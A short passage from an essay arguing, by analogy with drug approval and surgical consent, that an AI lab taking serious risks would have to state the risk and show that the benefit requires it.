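The lab would then have to meet the conditions under which medicine calls a risky drug safe. Regulators judge such a drug for a particular disease, using evidence from trials, and would not accept it for an otherwise healthy person with a headache. The patient can read the risks and refuse. A lab would likewise have to state its risk and show that it could not achieve nearly as much benefit by launching later or building a weaker system. The benefit would also have to come from the work that creates the risk, so a possible cure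 for ageing would not justify a risk taken to sell better office software.

Even a lab that met those conditions would have shown only that the risk was worth taking. A surgeon who thinks an operation is the patient's best hope may strongly recommend it, but if one in ten patients dies during the operation, the surgeon has to say so before asking for consent.
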